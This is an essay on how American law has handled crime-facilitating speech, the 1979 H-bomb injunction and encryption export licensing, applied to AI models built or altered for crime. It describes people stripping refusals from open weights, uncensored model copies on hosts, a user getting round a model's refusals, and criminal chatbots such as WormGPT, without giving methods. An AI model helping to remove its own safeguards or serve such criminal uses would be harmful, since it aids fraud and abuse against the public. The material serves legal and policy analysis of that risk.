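# How law and society have treated dangerous instructions, and what carries over to AI models built for harm

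## Dangerous instructions, harmful models and the legal terms needed

Books, articles and computer programs can make crimes easier to commit. Governments have sought court orders against such publications, required licences for them and prosecuted the people who wrote or sold them, and victims have sued. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence models that people alter or train for criminal use and then sell or give away. In the United States, the main limit on any legal response is the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting freedom of speech. Lawmakers in Britain, Germany and the European Union have more freedom to restrict speech.

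*Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, defines the term in its title as any communication that, intentionally or not, conveys information that makes it easier or safer for someone to commit a crime or a civil wrong, or to get away with one. Typically, the publisher has never met the person who commits the crime. In 1993, for example, James Perry murdered three people by following a manual for contract killers, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual* recounts. The publisher had sold about 13,000 copies.

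The definition covers much more than murder manuals. Volokh's examples include a newspaper that names a witness, an article on security flaws in an operating system, and a driver who flashes his lights to warn others of a speed trap. If a court held that speech loses protection whenever the speaker knows it will help some criminal, the newspaper's report and the security article would lose protection along with the murder manual. Most of this material is also dual-use, meaning it has both lawful and harmful uses, and the publisher usually can't tell which readers intend a harmful one.

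### Text, programs and models

For a bomb manual to cause harm, somebody has to read it, understand it, find the materials and carry out the steps, and they may fail at any of these.

A program requires much less of its user than a description of the same method in ordinary English, which is dangerous only because a person can learn from it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the murder-manual case, the Fourth Circuit mentioned an earlier prosecution of people who distributed software for recording and analysing bets on sporting events. An illegal bookmaker could run that software without knowing how it worked. Volokh made a similar point about source code, the form of a program that people write and read. A computer can translate and run it without any human reading it first, so Volokh left open whether courts should treat restrictions on code like restrictions on text.

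A model responds to requests rather than containing a fixed set of instructions or performing a fixed act. A user can ask it a question or have it write a program, and some models can also make images. A user who gets stuck can describe the difficulty and ask again, which no printed manual allows. Unlike the publisher of a manual, who chose every word in it, the publisher of a model may never have seen the answer that helped the criminal.

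### Weights, fine-tuning and open release

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. A typical model has billions of them. Even a skilled engineer cannot learn what a model does by reading its weights, as Alan Rozenshtein explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024); the engineer has to run the model or analyse it with other software. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, lets people who could never afford to train a large model from scratch adapt one to their own ends. Developers use the same kind of training to make their models refuse harmful requests. Those refusals are in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove them.

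A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and let customers use the model over the internet, which lets it watch for abuse, close accounts and correct the model. If it publishes the weights instead ("open release"), it gives up those controls. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones and described the technical safeguards for open-weight models as immature.

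People usually publish weights through a host, a service that stores and distributes files that others upload. The largest study of what happens next is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). It counted 3,471 original models on the host Hugging Face from which someone had deliberately removed the refusals between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies, about 2.4 for each original. Most people who repackage models did not make the originals. They compress a model to run on an ordinary computer, then post it under their own accounts, in several formats and sometimes on other hosts.

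This is why nobody can recall a released file. If the host deletes the original, the copies stay up, and if it deletes the copies, people still have what they downloaded. But a host can make these models harder to find by acting against a few busy accounts. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies, and one of the three, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data.

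The numbers are rough because 10a Labs used a language model to sort the models and counted uploads, some of which may contain the same weights. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study of cybercrime, reports a much larger figure of 17,104 "uncensorship-related" models. That figure is the number its searches returned, so it is more comparable to the 17,727 candidates 10a Labs started with than to the final 10a Labs count.

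### Four test models

Four imagined cases help to show what a given legal rule would catch.

- Model A is a general model that a user misuses. Its developer trained it to refuse criminal requests, but the user finds a way round the refusals and commits a fraud with the result.
- Model B is a general model whose refusals the publisher removed before posting it for anyone to download. The publisher mentions no crime. Some people use it for fiction or security testing, and some use it for crime.
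- Model C is a model that someone fine-tuned for one crime and sells to criminals, in a forum where they gather.
- Model D has exactly the same weights as C, but a researcher publishes it, with a paper, so that defenders can study it and learn to detect its output.

Model B has thousands of real counterparts. 10a Labs also looked for software built on such models and found 1,643 applications. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because they could also serve lawful purposes. Model B also has a commercial counterpart, which one company commissioned and sells access to. Counterparts of C include generators of child-abuse images and criminal chatbots such as WormGPT. Volokh's article describes an older parallel to D, the virus code that people post on public websites, where both those who want to block viruses and those who want to spread them can find it.

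C and D are purpose-built harmful models, meaning that someone trained or altered them to serve a particular kind of crime or abuse. A is not one. B is harder to classify because its publisher altered it deliberately but for no crime in particular. Because C and D are the same file, a rule based only on the file must treat them alike. A rule can distinguish them only by what the publisher wanted, who the customers were or how the publisher advertised.

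### Coverage, protection and the two levels of scrutiny

A First Amendment claim raises two questions. The first is coverage, meaning whether the Amendment applies to the activity at all. If it does, the second is protection, meaning whether the restriction must be struck down. Mark Tushnet (2017), in *The Coverage/Protection Distinction in the Law of Freedom of Speech*, treats the distinction as an important part of the doctrine, though one that recent Supreme Court decisions have put under pressure.

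A man who offers money for a murder uses only words, yet a prosecutor can charge him with solicitation without having to justify the law under the First Amendment. *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* places solicitation outside the amendment's coverage, along with conspiracy, much of labour law and many other kinds of regulated speech. The article traces that boundary mainly to politics and culture and only a little to legal theory, which is a reason for caution in predicting where courts will place something as new as model weights.

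If the First Amendment applies, the outcome depends heavily on which test the court uses. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes two common ones. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that its law is the least speech-restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must prove that the law is not substantially broader than necessary to serve an important interest. Governments seldom pass the strict test but often pass the intermediate one. Courts customarily apply strict scrutiny to laws aimed at the content of speech, and intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden speech while regulating something else.

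Two recent cases show the difference. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because it found that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally. *Chiles v. Salazar* concerned Colorado's ban on therapy meant to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. A counsellor who only talked to her clients challenged the ban. Two lower courts treated it as a rule about professional conduct and let it stand, according to *The First Amendment in Therapy*. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the ban regulated speech by viewpoint when applied to talk therapy. SCOTUSblog reports that the justices sent the case back for strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

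Dual-use material raises a further difficulty because, Volokh argues, strict scrutiny has two meanings. When cities banned handing out leaflets to prevent litter, the Supreme Court said they should punish the people who littered instead. Those bans didn't target content, so the reasoning applies even more strongly to a law that does. On this approach, a state couldn't ban a manual with substantial lawful uses, however much the ban would reduce crime. But in another case, four justices applied strict scrutiny and still approved a ban on all electioneering within a hundred feet of a polling place, including innocent electioneering, because they thought nothing less would prevent the abuses. A ban on Model D might fail under the leaflet approach but survive under the electioneering one.

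A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that stops publication in advance, rather than punishing it afterwards. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program and the paper that described it, and the department refused. The usual complaint against prior restraints is that the censor acts on a prediction, as the department did here, when Bernstein had published nothing and harmed no one.

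### Brandenburg and why instructions fit it badly

The best-known American rule on dangerous speech comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm. The film showed hooded figures, some with guns, around a burning cross. It also showed the leader saying there might have to be "some revengeance taken" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating crime or violence as a means of political reform, and the trial court sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

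The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a state may not forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking unless the speaker aims it at "inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and it is likely to have that effect. The Court also repeated an older distinction between teaching in the abstract that violence is right and preparing a group for violent action.

Incitement works by persuasion, but instructions can help someone commit a crime without persuading anyone. Volokh breaks a typical crime down into the desire to commit it, the knowledge of how, and a belief that the risk of being caught is low enough (or a disregard of that risk). Advocacy supplies the desire, while instructions supply the knowledge and reduce the risk, often for someone who already wants to commit the crime. People can argue against a call to violence before anyone acts on it, but arguing doesn't remove a reader's knowledge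 of how to build a bomb.

Of the requirements in *Brandenburg*, imminence fits dangerous instructions and harmful models worst. It exists because a newly roused crowd may act before it has had time to think. Instructions appeal to people who plan, and a bomb design is at least as dangerous months before an attack as on the day before. Someone may likewise download a model this year and use it for a crime three years later. If *Brandenburg* were the only test, the seller of Model C would go free as long as he never urged his customers to act immediately.

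Most courts have not read it that way. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court in the murder-manual case, accepted the Justice Department's view that imminence matters only when the government restricts advocacy as such. But Volokh found two decisions in which the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied *Brandenburg* to practical advice, one on avoiding tax and one on running a gang. He noted in 2005 that the Supreme Court had never directly decided the question.

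Volokh would drop the imminence requirement and allow restrictions in three situations: when the speaker gives the information to a few people, knowing they are likely criminals; when the material has almost no lawful use, as with stolen passwords; and when it could lead to harm on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague. Model C fits the first situation if the seller deals with a handful of known buyers. It fits less well if he has a thousand anonymous subscribers, and he would then have to argue about whether the model has lawful uses.

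### Purpose, knowledge and the two kinds of liability

Many of the rules that could reach a publisher depend on the publisher's state of mind. In a 2021 U.S. Supreme Court opinion, Justice Elena Kagan took her definitions of purpose, knowledge and recklessness from the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American criminal law (American Law Institute, 2021). A person acts with purpose when he "consciously desires" a result, and with knowledge when he is aware that the result is practically certain to follow, whether he wants it or not. In Kagan's examples, a driver who aims his car at a neighbour he hates acts with purpose. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in the road and keeps going acts with knowledge, because he knows he will hit the pedestrian even though he would prefer a clear road. Recklessness ranks below both and means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable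 risk.

Publishing to strangers blurs these categories. The researcher who releases Model D wants less crime but is aware that some unknown downloader will probably misuse the file. The seller of Model C may say he wants only the subscription fees. These differences matter for aiding and abetting, which makes a person liable for helping another commit a wrong if the helper had the required mental state. The Fourth Circuit thought that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability for a publisher who merely knew or could foresee that readers would misuse the information, but not for one who intended to help them do so.

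Liability can be criminal or civil. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for prison. In a civil case the injured person sues, usually for money, and needs less proof. The families of James Perry's victims brought a civil suit against the publisher of the manual. Volokh argues that the First Amendment should treat criminal and civil liability alike, because the threat of losing a house and savings can silence a speaker almost as effectively as the threat of jail. The Fourth Circuit assumed much the same.

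But they do not deter the same people. The threat of damages deters a publisher with assets but has little effect on a student with none. 10a Labs found that 61% of the people who strip refusals from models had published only one such model, so they seem more likely to be hobbyists than companies. A victim of a crime committed with Model B might therefore win in court and still find nobody able to pay.

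## Court orders that stop publication: the H-bomb article

A government can act before a crime occurs by asking a court for an injunction against publication, known as a prior restraint. The court enforces it by punishing anyone who disobeys. American courts have rarely granted one against a publisher, but in 1979 a federal judge's order kept a small magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb for six months.

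### What the Supreme Court had said before 1979

Minnesota once had a law that let courts shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a nuisance. A county attorney used it against *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis paper, over nine issues from the autumn of 1927. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down but said the protection against prior restraint had limits. It said nobody would question that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops.

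Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the government in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), holding that it had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint.

In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the justices disagreed about what would justify a court order stopping publication. Justice William Brennan would have allowed one only in wartime, for a danger comparable to a direct threat to troops, according to FindLaw's *New York Times v. United States Case Study*. Justice Potter Stewart thought the government was right about some of the documents, but voted against it because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable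 damage" to the nation. Justice Byron White held that the government had failed to justify an order, at least where Congress had not expressly authorised such orders. He left open whether the result would be different if Congress had authorised them.

### From the draft to the injunction

*The Progressive* was a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, for an article on government secrecy about nuclear weapons. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) reports that he spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing officials. The four physicists who wrote the book reviewed a draft of the article and later filed statements supporting the magazine. *The Christian Science Monitor* quoted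 Morland calling himself "an amateur atom spy".

One of the other reviewers, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens urged the magazine not to print the article and, when the editors refused, passed the draft to the Department of Energy. The editors also sent the department a copy and asked it to check the technical details. Judge Robert Warren found in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) that this copy arrived on 27 February 1979.

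Officials told the editors that publication would break the law and offered to help them rewrite the secret passages. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued the next day. On 9 March Warren, a judge in Milwaukee, issued a temporary restraining order, a short ban that gives both sides time to prepare for a hearing.

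At the hearing on 26 March, Warren had sworn written statements from many experts who contradicted each other. He rejected a suggestion that he appoint a panel of experts to advise him, because he thought it would only add more opinions. Instead he offered mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives, chaired by a lawyer, and gave the parties until two o'clock to accept. The parties did not agree, and he issued a preliminary injunction, which would last until a final decision in the case.

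### Restricted data

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Unlike most secrets, "restricted data" under the Act is secret without an official deciding to classify it, so lawyers call it "born secret". The term covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and some data on nuclear materials and energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data, so the government applies it even to ideas that a private person works out from library books. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work, as Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI "Born Secret"?*.

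The Act forbids anyone to disclose restricted data with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. It also lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against anyone about to do so. "Reason to believe" is easier to prove than purpose or knowledge. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, swore he was convinced that the article would benefit the country, but Warren still found that the defendants had reason to believe the opposite. Zhang and Henderson observe that Warren seems to have treated this as settled once the government had shown the information was dangerous.

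### Warren's argument

Warren gave four main reasons for the injunction. Congress had passed a statute on exactly this subject. Publication would cause grave, irreversible harm. The public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details. Finally, wrongly allowing publication could do far more harm than wrongly blocking it.

Warren called the statute the "most vital" difference from the Pentagon Papers case. The statute meets White's reservation, but it does less to satisfy Brennan or Stewart, because Congress cannot authorise what the First Amendment forbids, and no appeal court had decided whether Congress could make a citizen's own deductions secret. Warren also said, though he didn't need to, that the likely injury would justify an injunction even without a statute. A government could quote that remark about any sufficiently dangerous technology.

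The judge conceded that the article was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of talented scientists. But only five countries had the weapon twenty-six years after the first American device, and he thought the article could help a medium-sized nation avoid blind alleys and get there faster. He recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had missed a basic point about chain reactions and that no other physicist noticed for about a year, which shows that a simple idea can save a weapons programme a lot of time.

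But Morland's article is a weak match for the exception in *Near*. An enemy can sink a troopship within days of reading its sailing date, while DeVolpi and colleagues judged that a government starting from the article would need a multibillion-dollar development effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Warren found that the article "could materially reduce" the time some countries needed, but then concluded that publication "will result in" direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Stewart's test required the damage to be sure, so applying it strictly would probably have defeated the injunction.

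Warren saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details. DeVolpi and colleagues, who were allies of the magazine, had also told the editors that Morland could make his case with far less specific material. Sam Day, the managing editor, thought the details were a main part of the article's value, because an air of mystery around the bomb kept ordinary people out of the debate. The government bears the heavy burden of justifying an injunction, and a judge who asks whether the public needs something comes close to making the publisher justify printing it. Warren's point is stronger as a way to judge how much the public lost through the injunction, since the government wanted only certain passages removed and the magazine was free to print the rest.

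Warren's opinion relied most on what he called the "disparity of risk". A court can lift an injunction it granted by mistake, but nobody can undo a nuclear war that results from wrongly refusing one. This argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but the benefit of an injunction depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how much publication raises its probability, and how much of that increase the injunction prevents. Warren had a clear view of only the first. If the other two are close to zero, the benefit may be small even when the catastrophe is enormous. Without some estimate of them, a court could use the same argument to suppress almost anything that someone could connect to a nuclear war.

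### Was the secret already public?

The magazine argued from the start that other people could get the same information elsewhere, in which case the injunction prevented very little. Hans Bethe, a physicist and the government's most prominent witness, swore that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in the manuscript. Morland recalls in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* that Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the government's Livermore laboratory, became the star witness for the other side. Warren accepted that some of the material was public but found that vital concepts were not. He added that selecting and combining the relevant facts had taken skill, so the article could be dangerous even where it drew on harmless sources.

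In June the defendants presented better evidence. The government had mistakenly declassified two official weapons reports, which had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. Both sides agreed that one of them revealed the essential ideas. On 15 June Warren still refused to lift the injunction. He held that the mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain, and that recent newspaper and magazine articles were too speculative to count. He admitted that he couldn't tell whether foreign scientists had seen the reports. Because the government bore the burden of proof, that uncertainty should have helped the magazine, but Warren said that nobody had shown the injunction to be ineffective.

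During the lawsuit, officials also confirmed in public court papers that Morland's description was essentially correct. DeVolpi and colleagues said nobody could have learned this from public sources, and they complained about the disclosure in a letter to Senator John Glenn. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but a student newspaper at Berkeley published it in defiance of the government.

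### The end of the case and its weight as precedent

Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, ran a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. The first design that the government classified would win. He was worried about what the *Progressive* case might do to the First Amendment, and he described a design of his own in a letter to another senator. He had not seen Morland's article. The department classified this letter too and got an order against the Berkeley newspaper, but the *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September. The *Chicago Tribune* had told the government it would also print parts of the letter.

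Three days earlier, appeal judges in Chicago had heard the magazine's case. By then the government was arguing that the First Amendment did not protect technical information. It dropped the lawsuit before the judges ruled, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

Richard Parker, in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* (2009), writes that the appeal court vacated the injunction but that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions. It is precedent only in the weak sense that later judges may borrow Warren's reasoning or ignore it. A district judge's decision does not bind other judges even in the same district, according to *David Shelby v. M. Gelios, et al* (2010), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, which would have decided the *Progressive*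 appeal. It does not bind even the same judge in a different case, as a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) makes clear.

The government has not always used the power it claimed. In 2015 the physicist Kenneth Ford published a memoir of his work on the hydrogen bomb after the Department of Energy had asked him for extensive cuts. The department did not try to stop the book, according to FAS's *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections*, although it kept some legal authority over the contents. (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists, whose brief in 1979 had persuaded Warren to try mediation.)

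### What a government would need to stop a release of weights

Suppose a government learns that someone is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines whether weights are protected expression. If they are not, the government may not have to meet the heavy burden for stopping publication. If they are, it needs most of what the government had in the 1979 H-bomb case.

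To stop a model's release, the government would want a statute to rely on, because Warren's remark that he could act without one is the least reliable part of his opinion. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already cover some models. If the public can retrieve nuclear weapons data from a model's published weights, some or all of the weights may be restricted data from the moment training puts the information in them. With a closed model, the developer can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be restricted data. If the weights are restricted data, the government could seek an injunction before an open release. It could also use the developer's published warnings about nuclear risk to show "reason to believe".

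This is a reading of existing law, and Zhang and Henderson have doubts about the policy behind it. They suggest that if an ordinary person can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets from public facts, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps toward a weapon. They also warn that the Act could override state laws on the same risks. Another objection is that a developer may not know that its model contains restricted data. If officials told the developer which answers were correct, they would confirm the secret, as they did with Morland. Using a company's warnings against it would also give other companies a reason to keep quiet.

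The Act doesn't cover models for fraud, malicious software or abuse images, because they contain no nuclear data. Biology has long seemed the obvious candidate for similar treatment. In 1979 the Federation of American Scientists told Warren that research on recombinant DNA might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish. But the Federation recommended negotiating such conflicts out of court, and didn't ask for a new class of information that is secret from the moment it is created.

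A judge also has to say what the defendant may not publish. This is easier in one respect with weights than with ideas, because a court can identify a particular file. RAND, a policy research organisation, contrasts weights, which a developer can keep in one place and secure, with the know-how behind them, which is spread among many people. But removing one ability from a model is much harder than deleting three paragraphs from an article and printing the rest. An injunction would therefore usually stop the whole release, including the lawful uses of a general model such as Model B. It would also leave other people free to produce something similar. Hansen worked out his own design without copying Morland's, and someone with the same base model and similar training examples could make a model like Model C.

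Courts could have better evidence of harm than they had in 1979. Nobody could test Morland's article without a weapons programme, but experts can run a model before its release and measure how much it helps someone cause harm. The standard for stopping publication remains very high. Criminals may use a model that writes fraudulent emails to rob thousands of people without causing the kind of national disaster that Stewart and Warren had in mind. A model that gave substantial help with a pandemic weapon would come much closer to meeting the standard.

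Finally, the government needs to find the defendant before he publishes. *The Progressive* had an office in Wisconsin, sent the government its article and said when it would publish. Someone who uploads weights need not tell anyone in advance, and a rule requiring notice would be closer to a licensing scheme than to an injunction. One order against one person can prevent a release, but once the weights are out, that order does nothing about the copies other people hold, some of them in other countries.

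These conditions favour an injunction against Model D over one against Model C, although the two files are identical. D's researcher has a known name and employer and may announce the release beforehand. C's seller may use an alias and live abroad, and the authorities may first learn of the model from its victims. The researcher's good intentions would not necessarily prevent an injunction, since Warren called the magazine's campaign "laudable" and stopped the article anyway. But the researcher can offer a compromise like the one the government wanted in 1979, by publishing the paper and giving the weights only to defenders whose identity and work someone has checked. C's seller has nothing similar to offer, because the harmful model is the product. An injunction could still work against him after sales have begun if he has sold only access and kept the weights on his own server, because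 taking the server offline would cut off every customer at once.

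## Licences before export or release: cryptography and model weights

A court order can stop a publication only if the government learns of it in time. A licensing rule requires the publisher to apply for permission and wait for an answer before publishing. For decades the United States used such a rule to limit the spread of strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it.

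### How an export licence works

Export control law lists items that nobody may send abroad without a licence. For software, a great deal depends on how the law defines "export". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997), which heard Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules, described the rules that the government adopted at the end of 1996. Posting encryption software on a website counted as an export unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against downloads from abroad. Under the general rules, giving controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States also counted.

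The exporter applied to the Commerce Department, which consulted other agencies and decided case by case whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. The department had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President. A rejected applicant could appeal within the government but apparently not to a court.

Under this system, a prosecutor only has to show that the item is on the list and that the defendant wilfully exported it without a licence. There is no need to prove that anyone used it to cause harm, or that the defendant wanted them to.

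### Encryption as a munition

For most of the twentieth century, cryptography was largely a government activity, and the State Department's Munitions List covered it along with tanks and body armour. The entry, quoted by Richey (1996) in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". A student's program could meet that description as easily as a military cipher machine. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, wanted exports controlled because strong encryption abroad makes foreign communications harder to read.

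When university researchers began publishing on cryptography in the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) looked for ways to see their work before it was published. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its conferences might break the export rules. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, then withdrew it after protests. Also in 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that requiring private scientists to get a licence before disclosing cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

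The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, settled for persuasion. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes but couldn't insist on them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers cooperated, but the system had no way to stop those who didn't, and open research on cryptography kept growing.

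### A program on the internet and a disk in the post

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon left the country. The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, on the theory that the program's spread abroad was an unlicensed export. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, by which time people all over the world were using PGP.

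In February 1994 Philip Karn, a software engineer, asked the State Department about Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several encryption programs. Within three weeks the department replied that it had no jurisdiction over the book. Karn then asked about a disk with the same code on it, and the department classified the disk as a "defense article". He appealed twice. In its final refusal, fifteen months after his request, the U.S. Department of State (1995) explained that it controlled such software because it "can function to encrypt communications", not because of any information in it.

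Karn sued and lost. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what belonged on the Munitions List, so Judge Charles Richey dismissed Karn's challenge to the listing and considered only the constitutional claims. He assumed that the First Amendment covered the code, but applied a version of intermediate scrutiny because the government was concerned with what the disk could do. Karn argued that the control was pointless, since foreigners could already get the programs and the NSA could break some of them. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and declined to look into it, whereas Judge Warren had at least examined whether the hydrogen bomb article contained anything new.

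Richey also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn admitted that using the code from the book took more time and effort. But once one person abroad has typed or scanned the code and posted the result, everyone else can download a working copy without that extra work. PGP's supporters later did this, exporting its source code as printed books and scanning them in Europe. Karn said in his amended complaint that copies of several programs from Schneier's book were already on internet sites outside the United States.

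### Why the government retreated

In November 1996 President Clinton moved export control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The new rules kept most of the old restrictions. Ordinary software was exempt from export control once it was publicly available, but encryption software was not. Clinton declared that exporting encryption could do harm even where foreigners had comparable products. A note in the rules exempted printed source code but not the same code on a disk, a distinction the judge in Bernstein's case called "intriguing if somewhat baffling". The rules made one concession to companies, which could export products with keys of up to 56 bits after a single review if they promised to develop products with "key recovery", a built-in way for someone other than the user to obtain the key.

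In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped most of these controls. Companies could sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after one review. Anyone could post publicly available encryption source code online if they emailed the government its web address.

The courts get much of the credit for this change, probably more than they deserve. The government may well have feared a final defeat, but it had not suffered one when it changed the rules. Bernstein won before his trial judge and then three appeal judges in 1999, but the Ninth Circuit withdrew that decision to rehear the case. Karn had lost. Peter Junger, a law professor who brought a similar challenge, won his appeal only in April 2000, after the change.

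Commercial pressure probably mattered more. American companies had to sell weakened versions of their products abroad just as online shopping and banking were creating demand for strong ones, and they had lobbied for the largest concession made in 2000. Their complaint was harder to answer if foreign customers could buy strong encryption from foreign companies, because the control then lost American companies sales without helping the NSA.

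The ease of copying software best explains the other concession, on source code. PGP had shown that a licence requirement could not keep free software inside the country. But the same requirement had restrained large companies for years, because they had sales to lose and could not hide. Most people use whatever encryption comes with the products they buy, so the controls probably weakened the protection of many people who had never heard of PGP.

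### The NSA's request of 2026

The NSA is now trying to slow cryptography research again. In the 1990s it worried about software that protects messages, and now it worries about AI that finds ways to break that protection. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

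*The New York Times* had reported two days earlier that both companies had paused such work at the NSA's request, but the statement did not announce a pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, adds that Google had paused too. The sources also said the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

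The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser published an argument against slowing research, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Goldwasser is a Turing Award winner and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use. But she argues that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument with approval, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government should decide who sees such work and when.

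Careful disclosure gives defenders time to replace weak systems, and the companies plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. But it doesn't protect a discovery from theft, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal this work. A pause would reduce that risk by leaving less to steal. How long the benefit lasts depends on how quickly foreign laboratories catch up. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap holds for code-breaking, a three-month pause would erase the American lead. The NSA has one advantage it lacked with PGP, because only a few companies hold the findings and nobody has posted them online.

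### The export rule on weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended export licensing to model weights. Its rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, with exceptions for many companies based in the United States and allied countries. It did not cover open weights, because the department judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

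The 2025 rule on model weights reversed the old treatment of encryption, under which posting a program online was itself an export. A company might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone. The rule could therefore help keep a company's most advanced weights from foreign rivals only if the company chose not to publish them.

In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. That left the general export laws, which mostly exempt published software and technology. Sanctions still restrict dealings with particular people and countries, and exporters may need a licence if they know their product will help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

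The US government may also control model releases unofficially. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He does not name the models or identify a legal power to block them.

### Why a capability threshold misses small criminal models

A small model built for crime would have come nowhere near the 2025 threshold. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a short piece of text. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 7 billion weights on 100 million tokens:

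6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The threshold is about 24 million times higher than that. If the model's original training used two trillion tokens, it took about 8 × 10²² operations, still less than a thousandth of the threshold.

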